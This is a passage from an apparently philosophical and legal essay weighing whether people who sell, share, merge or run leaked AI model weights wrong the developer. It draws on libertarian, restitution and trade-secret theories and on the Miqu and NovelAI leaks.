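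Gordon may not have wanted to bind Black. In a book review, he cited a passage from Rothbard's *Man, Economy, and State* (1962), under which an author must prove that the defendant copied the work "in violation of his or someone else's contract with the original seller". Gordon took this to suggest that people outside the contract may copy freely. Kinsella thinks the words "or someone else's" imply the opposite, since they would make a later holder liable for Green's breach. The 1962 passage is ambiguous, but *The Ethics of Liberty*, published twenty years later, clearly holds Black liable although he made no contract.

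Another of Gordon's objections is more useful to the developer. He doubts that rights exist only to settle conflicts over things that only one person can use at a time. He does not believe that the creator of an idea may stop others from using it, but he thinks Kinsella assumed this view is false without proving it. Kinsella answered that rights in ideas necessarily reduce people's existing rights in their physical property. Gordon agreed, but asked how far those property rights extended in the first place.

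Kinsella suspects that this question leaves room for a strange theory, on which the owner of a printer never acquired the right to print a novel that nobody had yet written. By the same reasoning, someone who bought a computer in 2024 might never have acquired the right to run a model trained in 2026. Kinsella thinks this repeats Rothbard's mistake, because it requires a separate permission for each use. The ordinary understanding of ownership supports him, since nobody who buys a hammer expects a list of the things she may build with it. But ownership has limits, and Gordon asks whether only other people's physical property can set them. The rule about stolen goods can't settle that question, because it determines who holds an existing title and doesn't create new ones.

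### J. C. Lester's case for owning ideas

Lester argues in *Against Against Intellectual Property* that people can own ideas. He understands liberty as the absence of impositions that others initiate. All property imposes a little on those it shuts out, but he thinks that property in land and ideas usually imposes less than its absence would. A developer could use this argument against the stranger without tracing title through the hacker and the poster.

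Lester rejects Kinsella's complaint that intellectual property makes the inventor a part-owner of everyone else's belongings. A landowner who keeps walkers off his field limits where they may go, but he does not own their bodies. Similarly, a developer that stopped the stranger from running one file would not own her computer, which she could still use for everything else. Lester is right that limiting what people may do with their things does not amount to owning them, but the developer still has to show that this particular limit is justified.

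To show that copying can injure an inventor, Lester imagines a man who builds a machine that makes widgets out of air and sunlight and never wears out. He makes a month's supply to sell. While he is away, someone else uses the machine to make the same number and gets to market first. The builder still has his machine and his widgets, but it would be absurd to tell him he has lost nothing.

The example shows that a person can wrong an owner without depriving him of his property. But the intruder used the builder's own machine, as a hacker would if he ran the model on the developer's servers. The stranger is more like someone who builds a second machine at home from a copy of the plans. The builder would lose just as many sales to her, but he would also lose them to an honest competitor who had designed a similar machine.

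Kinsella (2014), in *Anarchist Libertarian Jan Lester's Argument for Intellectual Property*, objects that libertarians should oppose aggression, not impositions in general. By aggression he means the use of someone's body or belongings without consent, so the stranger commits none. Lester would say that this definition assumes only physical things can be property. Lester's account avoids that assumption, but it requires comparing the burden on the developer of losing its exclusive position with that on everyone else of having to leave the file alone. People who disagree about leaked weights are likely to disagree about that comparison too.

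Lester would also end an inventor's exclusive right once someone else would probably have made the same discovery independently, and he expects a panel of experts would have to estimate that date. If the discovery is the file itself, the developer's right would never lapse, because nobody else would ever arrive at the same trillion numbers. If the discovery is a model that capable, and rivals were six months behind, the stranger would have to wait six months before running her copy.

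## People who use leaked weights: accomplices, knowing users and innocent users

If the developer has no title to the copies on other people's drives, its complaint against the people who run them must rest on something they did, or on what they gained from the leak. Some users are much more involved in a leak than others. In rough order of involvement:

1. A *rival* asks the developer's engineer to bring it the file.
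2. A *buyer* pays the engineer or the hacker for a copy.
3. A *sharer* passes on a file that is already public.
4. A *model-maker* trains the leaked weights further or merges them with others, and publishes the derivative model.
5. The *stranger* downloads a public copy that she knows has leaked, and runs it at home.
6. A *customer* uses an app without knowing that it runs on leaked weights.

### Joining in a breach

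Kinsella's main concession to companies that lose secrets is that courts may stop a competitor from using a secret it solicited, though only in "narrowly defined cases". In his example of the soft drink formula, the employee does not break his agreement until he reveals the formula to someone, so a competitor that solicits it takes part in the breach, although it has signed nothing. Kinsella compares the competitor to the driver of a getaway car and to a mafia boss who orders a killing, both of whom are liable for what someone else did.

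The exception applies easily to weights. If a rival offers the engineer $10 million for the file and she hands it over, the rival has induced the breach, because she had not broken her promise before the offer. The rival then has the same duty of repair as a hacker, and unlike the engineer, it can probably afford to pay for the losses.

Sources disagree about whether trade secret protection began in Roman law. A commentary on American trade secret law, hosted by WIPO, the United Nations' intellectual property agency, traces it to a Roman remedy against anyone who induced another person's employee to reveal business secrets. The legal historian Alan Watson has called this a myth. The "employee" was a slave, and in Watson's view the remedy protected owners against people who corrupted their slaves, whether or not any secret was involved.

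The exception is harder to reconcile with Kinsella's theory of contract. An accomplice is liable because he helps someone violate a right. But if contracts can only transfer ownership, an engineer who leaks the file after merely promising not to violates no enforceable right. An engineer who agreed to forfeit $5 million if she leaked it, and pays, has done everything the contract requires. Unlike a getaway driver, the rival has then helped her do something she was free to do at a price.

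Kinsella can still argue that the rival is liable, because the developer owns the computers. An engineer who is allowed to use them only for her work trespasses if she copies the file, and a rival that asked her to copy it is an accomplice to the trespass. This preserves his conclusion but makes the rival's liability depend on the conditions the developer set for using its computers.

Buyers are harder to classify because they may become involved only after the weights are copied. Suppose the engineer copies the file and then offers it to a buyer who never asked for it. She has not yet disclosed anything when they agree on a price, so the buyer takes part in the disclosure much as the rival did. But the hacker never promised secrecy. His wrong was breaking in, and he had done that before the buyer heard of him. On a strict reading of the exception, someone who buys the weights from the engineer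 is therefore an accomplice, while someone who buys the same weights from the hacker is not.

A contract-only theorist can soften this result. The hacker's duty of repair includes not spreading his copy, and a buyer who knows about the break-in and takes a copy helps him violate that duty. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, quote the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who defined an accessory after the fact as someone who knows of a felony and "receives, relieves, comforts, or assists the felon". A buyer who knows about the break-in and pays the hacker $10 million presumably fits this definition.

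### Copies that are already public

The exception no longer applies once the file is public, because the engineer has already revealed the secret and the stranger can no longer help her break her agreement. In Kinsella's story about Jed's oil, after Cooter talks at the barbershop, one of the men there tips off his nephew, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, and soon everyone in the area knows about the oil. The man has helped to ruin Jed's plan, but Kinsella does not suggest that Jed has any claim against him. On this view, someone who passes on leaked weights owes the developer nothing.

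File-sharing networks make it harder to say when a leak is complete. Large weight files often spread by BitTorrent, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. The software divides a file into pieces, and people who download a piece normally upload it to others. Suppose the engineer offers the two-terabyte file by BitTorrent. Sending one copy takes four and a half hours, so sending ten herself would take almost two days. But because the downloaders exchange pieces, she can disconnect once she has uploaded every piece. If the developer cuts her off after four hours, about a tenth of the file is missing and nobody has a working copy.

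During those first hours, downloaders who know what the file is are helping the engineer disclose it, so the accomplice exception should cover them. It doesn't cover people who join the next day, even though they do the same thing with the same software. If the poster uploaded the file, even the first downloaders are only helping someone who never promised anything.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), offers a way to treat early and late downloaders alike. So many airmen bombed Dresden in 1945 that no single one made a noticeable difference to the city's destruction, but Kutz argues that each was accountable because each intentionally did his part in something they were doing together. People who leave their software running so that others can get the weights are also taking part in a joint project. This only establishes who shares responsibility for spreading the file,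 so the developer still has to show that spreading it violates a right.

### Demand for stolen weights

Someone who obtains weights after a theft did not cause it, but thieves act on what they expect other people to do. A company that announces it will pay $10 million for any leading model's weights solicits a leak as clearly as one that writes to a particular engineer. A company that has twice bought stolen models and asked no questions makes almost the same offer without announcing it. Kinsella's exception covers a competitor that "actively solicits" a breach, and it is reasonable to count a habitual buyer as soliciting. The exception would no longer be narrow if it also covered everyone who would welcome a leak.

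Goodin and Pasternak (2016) go further in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, arguing that even people who cannot avoid benefiting from someone else's wrong do wrong themselves if they intend in certain ways to benefit from it and act on that intention. A start-up might hear rumours of a leak and rent chips so that it can sell access to the model on the day the file appears. If the leaker knows nothing of its plans, the start-up has encouraged nobody, so Kinsella could not call it an accomplice. But its conduct is worse than that of people who happen to find the file later, and it could easily have avoided benefiting.

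Free downloads probably encourage leaks less than purchases do, because they reward the leaker only with attention, but the effect might still matter. Suppose 100,000 downloads of one leaked model raise the chance of another leak by ten percentage points, and that the next leak would cost a developer $90 million. On average, each download then adds one in a million to the chance of a leak, at an expected cost of $90. The real figure could be much lower, but $90 would be a lot of harm to cause out of curiosity.

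However, that harm would fall on the next developer whose weights leaked. The stranger would therefore owe possible future victims a duty not to encourage theft, but she might not owe it to the developer whose weights are already public. This duty also wouldn't require her to delete a copy she had already downloaded, because running it in private doesn't encourage anyone to steal.

### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

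The stranger may owe the developer something even if she took no part in the leak and didn't encourage another. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Butt argues that people who benefit from an injustice can have a duty to compensate its victims, even if they had no part in it and did not choose the benefit. He reasons that if we condemn an act because of the harm it does, we should be willing to help undo that harm. So, on his view, someone who calls an act unjust but refuses to give up what she gained from it undermines her own condemnation. Butt does not require the victims to be in need, so even a very rich company could use his argument.

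The argument is promising for the developer because it doesn't assume that anyone owns information. Contract-only theorists agree that the hacker wronged the developer by breaking in. The stranger seems to owe the developer something if she benefits from that wrong while the developer still suffers from it.

Butt limits what she owes, and illustrates the limit with an example from another philosopher, Robert Fullinwider. My neighbour pays a company to repave his driveway, but an enemy of his switches the instructions and the workers repave mine. Suppose the work cost £500, but I would have paid only £200 for it. In Butt's view I may owe my neighbour £200, because paying £500 would leave me worse off than if nothing had happened. If the enemy repays my neighbour in full, I owe nothing.

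We can work out the stranger's debt the same way. Suppose the developer charges $2,000 a year for access to its model, but a year's use is worth only $300 to the stranger and costs her $100 in electricity. She gains $200, so she owes at most $200. If 100,000 strangers each paid that amount, the developer would receive $20 million towards a loss of $90 million.

The case of Jed's oil is a problem for Butt. Suppose one of the neighbours would have sold his land to Jed for $100,000 and can now get $1 million. Cooter's trespass made him $900,000 better off and Jed worse off. By Butt's reasoning, the neighbour should apparently hand over as much as $900,000 if Cooter can't pay. Few people would accept this. Jed had no right to buy the land from people who didn't know what it was worth, so it is hard to see why they should compensate him for losing the chance. In a later defence of the principle,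 *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, Butt acknowledges that its supporters have to explain which benefits it covers.

Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, propose a limit that handles this case better. They argue that an innocent beneficiary owes the victim something only if keeping the benefit prolongs the wrongful harm. The simplest way to prolong it is to keep a thing, or an amount of value, that the victim has a claim to. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, she must return it. But if two people meet while sheltering in a café after a terrorist bombing and later become rich as business partners, they owe the injured no share of their profits. Jed's neighbours are more like the business partners, because they hold nothing that Jed had a claim to.

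Because of this limit, Butt's argument loses its advantage for the developer. If the developer owns the weights, the stranger holds something it has a claim to, and she must delete the file. If nobody can own them, she holds nothing that belongs to the developer. Susan received John's car, but the stranger did not receive the value the developer lost, because the leak destroyed the developer's exclusive position without transferring it to anyone.

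Barry and Wiens also recognise duties for people who gain from an unfair practice, such as men whose firm promotes them under rules that disadvantage women. The developer could claim a similar right to a market in which nobody competes using stolen work. But it would have to argue for that right, since a contract-only theorist denies that developers have it.

### People who choose to benefit

The stranger is not a wholly innocent beneficiary, because she knows where the file came from and could delete it. The philosopher Avia Pasternak argues that people who benefit from a wrong when they could have refused to violate a duty to its victims, and may owe them more than they gained. In her example, which Unterreiner describes in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, a company knowingly does business with a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory can't fully compensate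 the workers, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay them more than it gained from the deal.

Unterreiner thinks this duty covers too many people. News organisations that oppose an unjust president may gain readers because of his injustices, and their executives could have chosen other careers, but it would be strange to penalise them. A security firm that investigates leaks for a living is in the same position. Unterreiner would condemn only people who accept a benefit voluntarily and mean to use the injustice primarily for their own advantage. On his view, a start-up that sells access to leaked weights acts wrongly, but a researcher who downloads them to find out how dangerous the model is may not.

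In the factory example, the workers have a right against mistreatment, and a company that keeps placing orders may help to keep the mistreatment going. A leak is also different in this respect, because the stranger doesn't prolong a break-in that ended months ago by running a model at home. Her choice to benefit makes her conduct look worse, but any duty she owes the developer to stop must come from a right that her own use violates.

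Another philosopher, Tom Parr, thinks a benefit is "morally tainted" if the wrongdoer intended the beneficiary to have it, because keeping it allows a bad plan to succeed. Applied to weights, this view oddly gives strangers more reason to delete a model if an idealistic engineer leaked it for everyone to use than if a hacker stole it for one paying customer and the file got out by accident. Their use fulfils the wrongdoer's plan only in the first case. Goodin and Barry more plausibly deny that a wrongdoer's intentions can taint people who had no part in the wrong.

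Even if the stranger must give up what she gained, she may not owe it to the developer. Duus-Otterström explains in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* that Butt's principle gives the victim a claim to the benefit, but that Goodin has also defended returning tainted benefits to society as a whole. On that view, the stranger could pay the $200 she gained into public funds, and the developer would have no grounds for complaint. Goodin and Barry would compensate the victim first, but they think beneficiaries should give up their gains even if the victim has already received enough compensation.

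### Miqu and a developer that did not seem to mind

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the weights of an unknown language model on Hugging Face. An anonymous user linked to them on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model performed nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark, and that it used the same prompt format as models from the French developer Mistral. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model whose numbers had been rounded.

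Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that the model was his company's. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2. A watermark is a hidden mark that can identify a model or show who received a particular copy. Mensch also appears to have commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding removal.

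When someone reported the page to Hugging Face under the heading *Ethical issue(s)*, a user defended it, arguing that Mistral did not seem to care, that nobody can take back a leaked model and that the leak gave more people access to AI. Mistral's attitude is the best of these reasons, because a developer can give up a complaint. The joke about attribution was not a licence, but a stranger who read it had some reason to think that Mistral did not mind her running the model. The claim that nobody can take back a leak is weaker, because each stranger can still delete her own copy. The appeal to wider access would excuse leaking any model.

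The Decoder reported that in early tests Miqu mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published. Another user posted a version converted back to a larger number format, and hobbyists used the model to make others. The maker of a popular merge called Midnight Miqu warned users that it was derived from leaked weights, that Mistral had been relaxed about this so far, and that anyone running it did so at their own legal risk. People who read the warning and downloaded the merge were knowing users of leaked weights, even though none of the files they received was identical to the leaked one. In July 2024 Mistral published the weights of a more capable model, Mistral Large 2, for research and non-commercial use.

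### NovelAI and the merged models

Anlatan, which runs NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and AI-generated pictures, took its leak more seriously. In October 2022, days after NovelAI launched its image generator, someone broke into the company's code repositories, and the generator's weights appeared online. The following month, Google received a copyright notice in Anlatan's name requesting action against an online notebook that people were using to distribute the files. By then the weights had reportedly begun to spread inside other models.

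Leaked weights spread through merging. In the simplest kind of merge, a program averages the corresponding numbers of two models with the same structure. If a parameter is 0.20 in the leaked model and 0.40 in another, and the leaked model counts for 30% of the average, the merged value is 0.34. If someone then merges the result equally with a third model, the leaked share falls to 15%. Neither merged file matches the original, so checking them against a list of stolen files doesn't reveal the leaked weights.

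Model-makers could not always say what their own models contained. A user asked the maker of a model on Hugging Face whether it was based on the leaked NovelAI model or a merge containing it. The maker said it was not, but that the leaked model might have come in with one of the models they had merged, and that they had forgotten which ones they had used. They planned to build the next version only on a model that had not leaked, but did not want to do so yet because remaking the model would be expensive and, for now, rather a waste of time.

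Goodin and Barry think that beneficiaries should take all reasonable measures to find out whether their gains came from a wrong. For a model-maker, that includes keeping a list of the models used in a merge, which takes almost no effort. If the model-maker is still unsure, they suggest giving up a share of the gains equal to the probability that those gains came from a wrong. A model-maker who had earned $1,000 from a merge, and thought there was a 30% chance that those earnings depended on leaked weights, would give up $300. This sum can't be worked out from the leaked model's share of the merge, because a model that makes up 15% of the mixture might account for most of the merged model's skill at drawing hands, or for none of it.

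Goodin and Barry leave open what people should do when they can't separate a tainted benefit from something that is rightfully theirs. A model-maker who has modified leaked weights is in this position, because the changes can't be separated from the weights. Someone who spent a year on further training has a stronger case for keeping the result and paying something instead than someone who spent an afternoon averaging files and would lose little by starting again.

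Technical tests can help a model-maker who has kept no records. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of tracing image and video models, including watermarks, "fingerprints" that identify a model by its characteristic features, and analysis of which models descend from which. The open problems it lists include making these methods robust against people who try to defeat them and producing evidence that others can understand. A suspicious result would therefore be a good reason to investigate further, but a clean result would not prove that a merge contained no leaked weights.

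When people complained about the leaked model, one user replied that NovelAI had itself taken artists' work to train it. If that training wronged the artists, model-makers who used the weights benefited from that wrong as well as from the break-in, and Butt's principle might require them to compensate the artists too. NovelAI would then have a weaker claim to whatever money the model-makers gave up, though they would not be entitled to ignore its complaint.

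### Customers who do not know

A customer who pays for an app without knowing that it runs on leaked weights has done nothing wrong on any of these views. American law treats her more leniently than a user who knew or had reason to know where the weights came from. Goodin and Barry would say that if she later finds out, she must give up the benefit as soon as practicable.

Her benefit may be small. Suppose she pays $20 a month for the app, and an equally good legitimate service would cost $25. She gains $5 a month from the leak, and the app's owner gets the rest of the benefit by charging for a model the owner never paid to train. If the owner knows where the weights came from, the developer has much better reason to pursue the owner than the customer.

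Some customers would find it hard to stop using the app immediately. A hospital might have built its appointment system around it and need three months to replace it. The law of restitution recognises a defence called change of position, which Barry and Wiens discuss. If someone innocently makes plans around a benefit, and returning it would leave her worse off than if she had never received it, the victim's claim against her weakens and may disappear. The hospital could therefore reasonably use the app until it had a replacement. The defence does not protect someone who suspected the benefit's origins from the start, so an owner who downloaded the weights from 4chan could not plead the cost of starting again.

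If the app's owner fully compensated the developer, Barry and Wiens would say that the customers owed the developer nothing more, because no harm would remain for them to prolong. Under the contract-only account, the customers would owe the developer nothing even if it never received any compensation, and they could keep using the app after reading about the leak in the news.

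## Arguments that strangers must respect a secret

Under the contract-only account, the developer has no claim against most of the people who run its leaked weights. Few lawyers accept this, but those who reject it disagree about why. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, writes in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* that courts and scholars broadly agree that the law should punish misappropriation, but have argued for over a century about whether trade secrets belong to contract, property, criminal law or tort (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass). The answer matters most for strangers, who would be bound by a property right but not by someone else's promise.

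### Custom and the common law

Palmer's *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?* (1990) rejects patents and copyrights but accepts trade secrets. Palmer objects that patents and copyrights come from statutes, create scarcity that would not otherwise exist and restrict people who never agreed to them. Trade secrets grew out of the common law, which judges develop case by case, and he thinks they rest on contract or something close to it. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian, which disagrees with Palmer, counts his essay among the reasons libertarian opinion has turned against intellectual property.

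Palmer follows the philosopher David Hume in treating property as a solution to a coordination problem. People who might fight over who controls what tend to settle on an answer that stands out, such as that each person controls her own body and what she makes with it. Hume thought such a rule gains force slowly, as people experience the trouble that breaking it causes. A rule's origin therefore matters, because a rule that has survived many real disputes has a kind of evidence behind it that a new statute lacks. In *Why Do We Have Trade Secrets?*, Risch (2007) makes a similar point in economic terms, noting that judges have seen how people actually behave in thousands of trade secret cases.

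Palmer's account reaches only a little further than Kinsella's, though. He imagines a Coca-Cola chemist who prints the secret formula on leaflets and drops them over New York City. The company may take drastic legal action against the chemist and his conspirators, but the people who pick up the leaflets may make the drink themselves. A stranger who downloads leaked weights from a public website is in the same position. Palmer does include people with a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like an employee's, so he can hold an engineer liable even if she never signed anything. He also quotes with approval a court's statement that the law protects a secret against anyone who learns it by improper means, which would cover the photographers who flew over DuPont's plant. But near the end of the essay he limits the right to claims against people who break contracts or interfere with tangible goods,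 and the photographers did neither.

The common law went further and let owners sue some outsiders. Risch writes that trade secret law grew out of a need to hold third parties liable when they had no contract with the owner. In *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), a machinist had promised in writing to keep secret a process for making cloth from jute, then left to help start a rival factory. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed a suit against both him and his new partner, who had promised nothing. The court called the secret the owner's property, except against people who learned it in good faith. If long practice in the courts justifies the rule about employees, it seems to justify the rule about outsiders who know a secret was wrongly disclosed. It may even justify rights that Palmer would not welcome, such as publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their names and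 faces. *The Pragmatic Incrementalism of Common Law Intellectual Property* (Balganesh, 2010) groups these with trade secrets as intellectual property created by judges.

Palmer can reply that long practice isn't enough to justify a rule, which must also leave people free to use their own bodies and belongings. A ban on running a downloaded file fails that test. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the appeal to custom adding very little. The argument now depends on the premise about physical property that Kinsella also relies on, and anyone who doubts that premise has no separate reason to exempt the stranger from respecting the secret.

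### Weights as a kind of water right

Eric Claeys, a law professor at George Mason University, thinks trade secrets are property. In *Private Law Theory and Corrective Justice in Trade Secrecy*, Claeys (2011) argues that contract, tort and unjust enrichment cannot be the foundation of trade secrecy, because these bodies of law only correct violations of rights that come from somewhere else. Anyone who calls copying a secret a civil wrong must therefore first identify the right it violates. Claeys proposes a usufruct, a right to use something and enjoy its benefits without owning it outright.

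A mill owner beside a river has a right to the flow that turns his wheel. He does not own the water and cannot stop other landowners from running their own mills, but he can sue someone who diverts the stream. In *Intellectual Usufructs*, Claeys (2011) uses this comparison against scholars who deny that trade secrets are property because the holder has no general right to exclude. In his view, property is an exclusive right to determine the use of an asset. A developer cannot stop rivals from training equally good models, but it could still have the right to decide who uses its own weights file. Rights of this kind, called usufructs, are rights against everyone, as he explains in *Property's Conceptual Structure* (2025), so a stranger would need the developer's permission to use the file.

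Claeys defends such rights with a version of John Locke's theory that people come to own things by working on them. In the argument below, the first three steps roughly follow Claeys (2025), in *Natural Property Rights*, and the rest apply them to weights:

1. People need to use resources productively in order to survive and improve their lives.
2. Productive use takes planning, and nobody can plan if others may interfere at any time.
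3. So someone who puts a resource to productive use and makes her claim to it clear has a right to decide how to use it, provided that others have sufficient opportunities of their own and do not need that resource to survive.
4. A developer produces its weights by labour, uses them to serve customers and signals its claim by locking them away.
5. Other people remain free to train their own models, and nobody needs this particular file to survive.
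6. So the developer has a right to decide who runs the weights.

A company may still have laboured to produce its model's weights even though no engineer chose the trillion numbers. *Labor, Exclusion, and Flourishing in Property Law* (Claeys 2016) defines labour as intelligent and purposeful activity that produces goods useful for survival or "rational improvement". A brewer, for example, owns the beer without directing each yeast cell. It also matters little that employees did the work and investors supplied the money, since the employees agreed to work for the company in return for pay, and Locke likewise claimed the turf that his servant had cut.

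In this theory the right comes from productive use, so a large budget does not by itself create a strong claim. A company that spent $1 billion on a useless model would have a weaker claim than a student who trained a useful one for $100.

An obvious weakness of the comparison with rivers is that water one person diverts cannot turn another person's wheel, whereas the developer's copy of the weights works as well as it did before the leak. Lysander Spooner, a nineteenth-century American abolitionist who believed in perpetual property in ideas, answered this kind of objection by arguing that if a thing should be free whenever others can use it without hindering the owner, then anybody may borrow an idle hammer. Palmer responds that uses of a hammer can conflict later even if they don't now. This cannot happen with separate copies of a file. Law & Liberty's *Why "If Value, Then Rights" Is Untenable*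 adds that Locke approved of labour because it makes productive use of goods. That seems to favour a stranger who does something useful with the weights without interfering with the developer's servers.

Claeys's best reply is that the developer's productive use is selling access, and thousands of free copies interfere with that. An honest rival interferes with it too, so Claeys has to say that the right covers what the developer can earn from its own file, not its whole market. That position is coherent, but if property exists to make productive use easier, it matters whether developers would do less with their models without this right, which is partly a question of fact. Kades (2023) complains that no argument in Claeys's book has empirical support.

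### Unlicensed training data

A developer that bases its claim to secrecy on its own labour must also consider the labour of the people who wrote its training data, many of whom never agreed to this use. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle a suit by authors. The judge had held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not.

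Courts have long had to decide who owns a thing that one person made from another's materials. In *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850), New York's highest court gave whiskey to the owner of the corn because the distiller knew the corn was not his. In *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871), a man had cut someone else's timber and made it into barrel hoops, raising its value from $25 to about $700. Michigan's highest court thought he should keep the hoops and pay for the timber if he had cut it by honest mistake. By analogy, a developer seems to have a stronger claim to its model if it reasonably believed it was allowed to train on a book than if it knowingly used pirated copies.

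The analogy isn't exact, because the authors still have their books. But a developer that points this out still has its weights too, so if copying a text harms nobody while the author keeps the original, neither does copying a model. The developer can reply that authors publish books for others to learn from, while it never published its weights. It can also say that training makes something new out of a book, while the stranger runs the model unchanged. Both differences are real, but the first does not excuse piracy, because an author who publishes a book for paying readers has not offered it to everyone.

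A developer's use of unlicensed data does not give a stranger permission to use the model. In *Anderson v. Gouldberg* (1892), a man had apparently cut logs while trespassing, and other people then took the logs from him. Minnesota's highest court let him recover their value, because otherwise wrongful takings could go on without end. Similarly, the complaint against the developer belongs to the authors whose work it used without a license. A stranger who runs the leaked model pays them nothing and has no better claim to their work than the developer has. So unlicensed data weakens the developer's natural property right mainly against those authors, who may be entitled to a share of what the model earns.

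### Unreleased and retired models

The property theory gives less protection than current law to weights that a developer does not use. In *Use at Common Law and Under the Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (2010), Claeys explains that judges once required the holder of a secret to keep using it in business. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, also protects secrets that have only potential value. Claeys prefers the older rule because he thinks people who want a right in an intellectual work should actively use it.

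A developer that uses an unreleased model to write its own software should pass this test. It would have more trouble passing it for a half-trained version that it saved and forgot. Retired models fall in between. Hrdy and Lemley (2021), in *Abandoning Trade Secrets*, argue that even under current law a company can lose a trade secret by failing to draw economic value from its secrecy, for example if the information becomes obsolete or the company leaves the market. A developer that withdraws a model to move customers to a newer one still gains from secrecy, because a leaked copy would compete with the replacement. After a few years, when nobody would pay for either model, the developer would gain little from keeping the old one secret.

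### Confidential relationships

Lynn Sharp Paine, who taught business ethics at Harvard, thought trade secrets could be defended without calling them property. Her 1991 article answered the philosopher Edwin Hettinger, who held that anyone who wants to restrict the flow of ideas must justify doing so and suggested abolishing most trade secrets. Paine reversed this burden, arguing that ideas begin in somebody's mind and that other people have no general claim to hear them. A person may keep an idea to herself, tell a few friends or publish it, and getting it from her by theft or deceit does not make it common property.

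Paine argued that telling a colleague a secret in confidence does not make it common property. If people had to choose between silence and telling the whole world, she reasoned, they would find it hard to form friendships or work together. She concluded that third parties should also respect a confidence, even if they discover it by accident. She cited a 1917 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "the property may be denied but the confidence cannot be."

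The part of this argument about personality fits model weights badly. Control over disclosure matters to a person because her thoughts are part of who she is, but a model's trillion parameters were never anyone's thoughts, and a company has no personality for a leak to violate. The part about relationships is more promising. Paine asked whether it matters if the holder of a secret is a firm of two people or a corporation with 100,000 employees, and she thought that rules about confidence are useful in large firms too. Without them, employers would prefer to hire relatives and friends they already trust, and people without connections would lose out.

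Paine was right that size alone shouldn't disqualify a group. Suppose a union with 100,000 members keeps its strike plan secret, and an outsider finds the plan and sends it to the employer. The outsider seems to wrong the members by spoiling something they were doing together in confidence. A leak of a developer's internal messages would do similar damage, because staff would stop writing frankly to one another. A leak of the weights, the developer's most valuable file, costs the company a lot of money, but the engineers can go on working together much as before. Her argument therefore supports keeping a developer's discussions secret more strongly than it supports keeping the weights secret.

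The argument also weakens as the file spreads. Somebody who forwards the weights while only a few people have them helps override the developer's decision about who should have them. Once anyone can download them, a stranger who runs the model at home discloses nothing. Paine could answer that a theft does not put ideas into the common pool, however many people have since heard them. That seems right about a stolen diary, because the thousandth reader still intrudes on the writer, but it is much harder to see whom the thousandth user of a model intrudes on.

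Paine also appealed to fair competition. She imagined three entrepreneurs who show their cookie recipe to an investor, who then sells it to a multinational company that can bake the same cookies more cheaply. A start-up that sells access to leaked weights undercuts the developer in the same way, because it never had to pay for the training. Lemley objects that phrases like "commercial morality" have no content of their own. Norms vary between industries and change over time, and he doubts that a court would now condemn someone for looking at DuPont's plant on Google Earth. Norms about leaked weights are also unsettled. Mistral's chief executive joked about the Miqu leak, while NovelAI's owner apparently tried to get its files taken down. Paine could reply that nearly everyone condemns bribery and theft, and that uncertainty about borderline cases does not affect clear ones like these, but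 running a file that is already public is not a clear case.

### Whether developers would train less

Lemley argues that trade secrecy has the same purpose as patents and copyright. A company that can stop others from using its secrets can expect higher profits, so it has more reason to invest. He thinks trade secrets encourage investment better than patents in some ways. Protection begins at once, whereas American patents took an average of 2.77 years to issue in the late 1990s. Litigation is also cheaper. In 2007, a large trade secret case that went to trial cost each side about $1.75 million, compared with $5 million for a large patent case. A developer whose model will be out of date in a year could not wait for a patent, even if model weights could be patented.

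A right against strangers is worth more to a developer when a leak is more likely. Suppose a developer can train a model for $1 billion and earn $1.5 billion from it after running costs, a profit of $500 million. If the weights leak and anyone may run them, other companies sell cheap access and the developer loses $600 million. If the law forbids knowingly using leaked weights, established companies stay away and the developer loses only $100 million. With a 5% chance of a leak, the expected loss is $30 million without the law and $5 million with it. The $25 million difference would not stop the developer from training the model.

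But the law may also affect how often leaks happen. If thieves could find buyers openly and the chance of a leak rose to 60%, the expected loss without the law would be $360 million, leaving an expected profit of $140 million. Developers would then drop many less promising models. The 60% figure looks too high, because hackers, leakers and companies that solicit leaks would be liable even under the contract-only account. Moonshot AI also gave away the weights of a very large model, so at least some large training runs do not depend on secrecy. That is limited evidence, since a company that publishes its weights may have other ways to earn money from its model that its competitors lack. Without a right against strangers, frontier training would probably shrink somewhat but not collapse.

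Other defenders of trade secrets put less weight on incentives. Risch treats the encouragement of innovation as secondary and thinks the main economic benefit is that companies spend less on guarding their own secrets and trying to get other people's. Fromer (2019), in *Machines as the New Oompa-Loompas*, argues that cloud computing and machine learning have made secrets so much easier to keep that trade secret law now gives companies too large a reward, at the expense of people who would build on their work. Someone who thinks that developers are already moving dangerously fast will also see a stronger incentive for frontier training as a drawback.

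If the incentive argument succeeds, it can show that strangers owe a duty to the developer, and not only that they should obey a useful law, because conventions can create duties to particular people. Traffic rules exist for everyone's benefit, but a driver who ignores another driver's right of way wrongs that driver. Similarly, if a legislature has good reason to give developers a legal right in their weights and does so, a stranger who violates that right wrongs the developer. This duty depends on the law, so a stranger in a country with no such law would owe the developer nothing on this ground.

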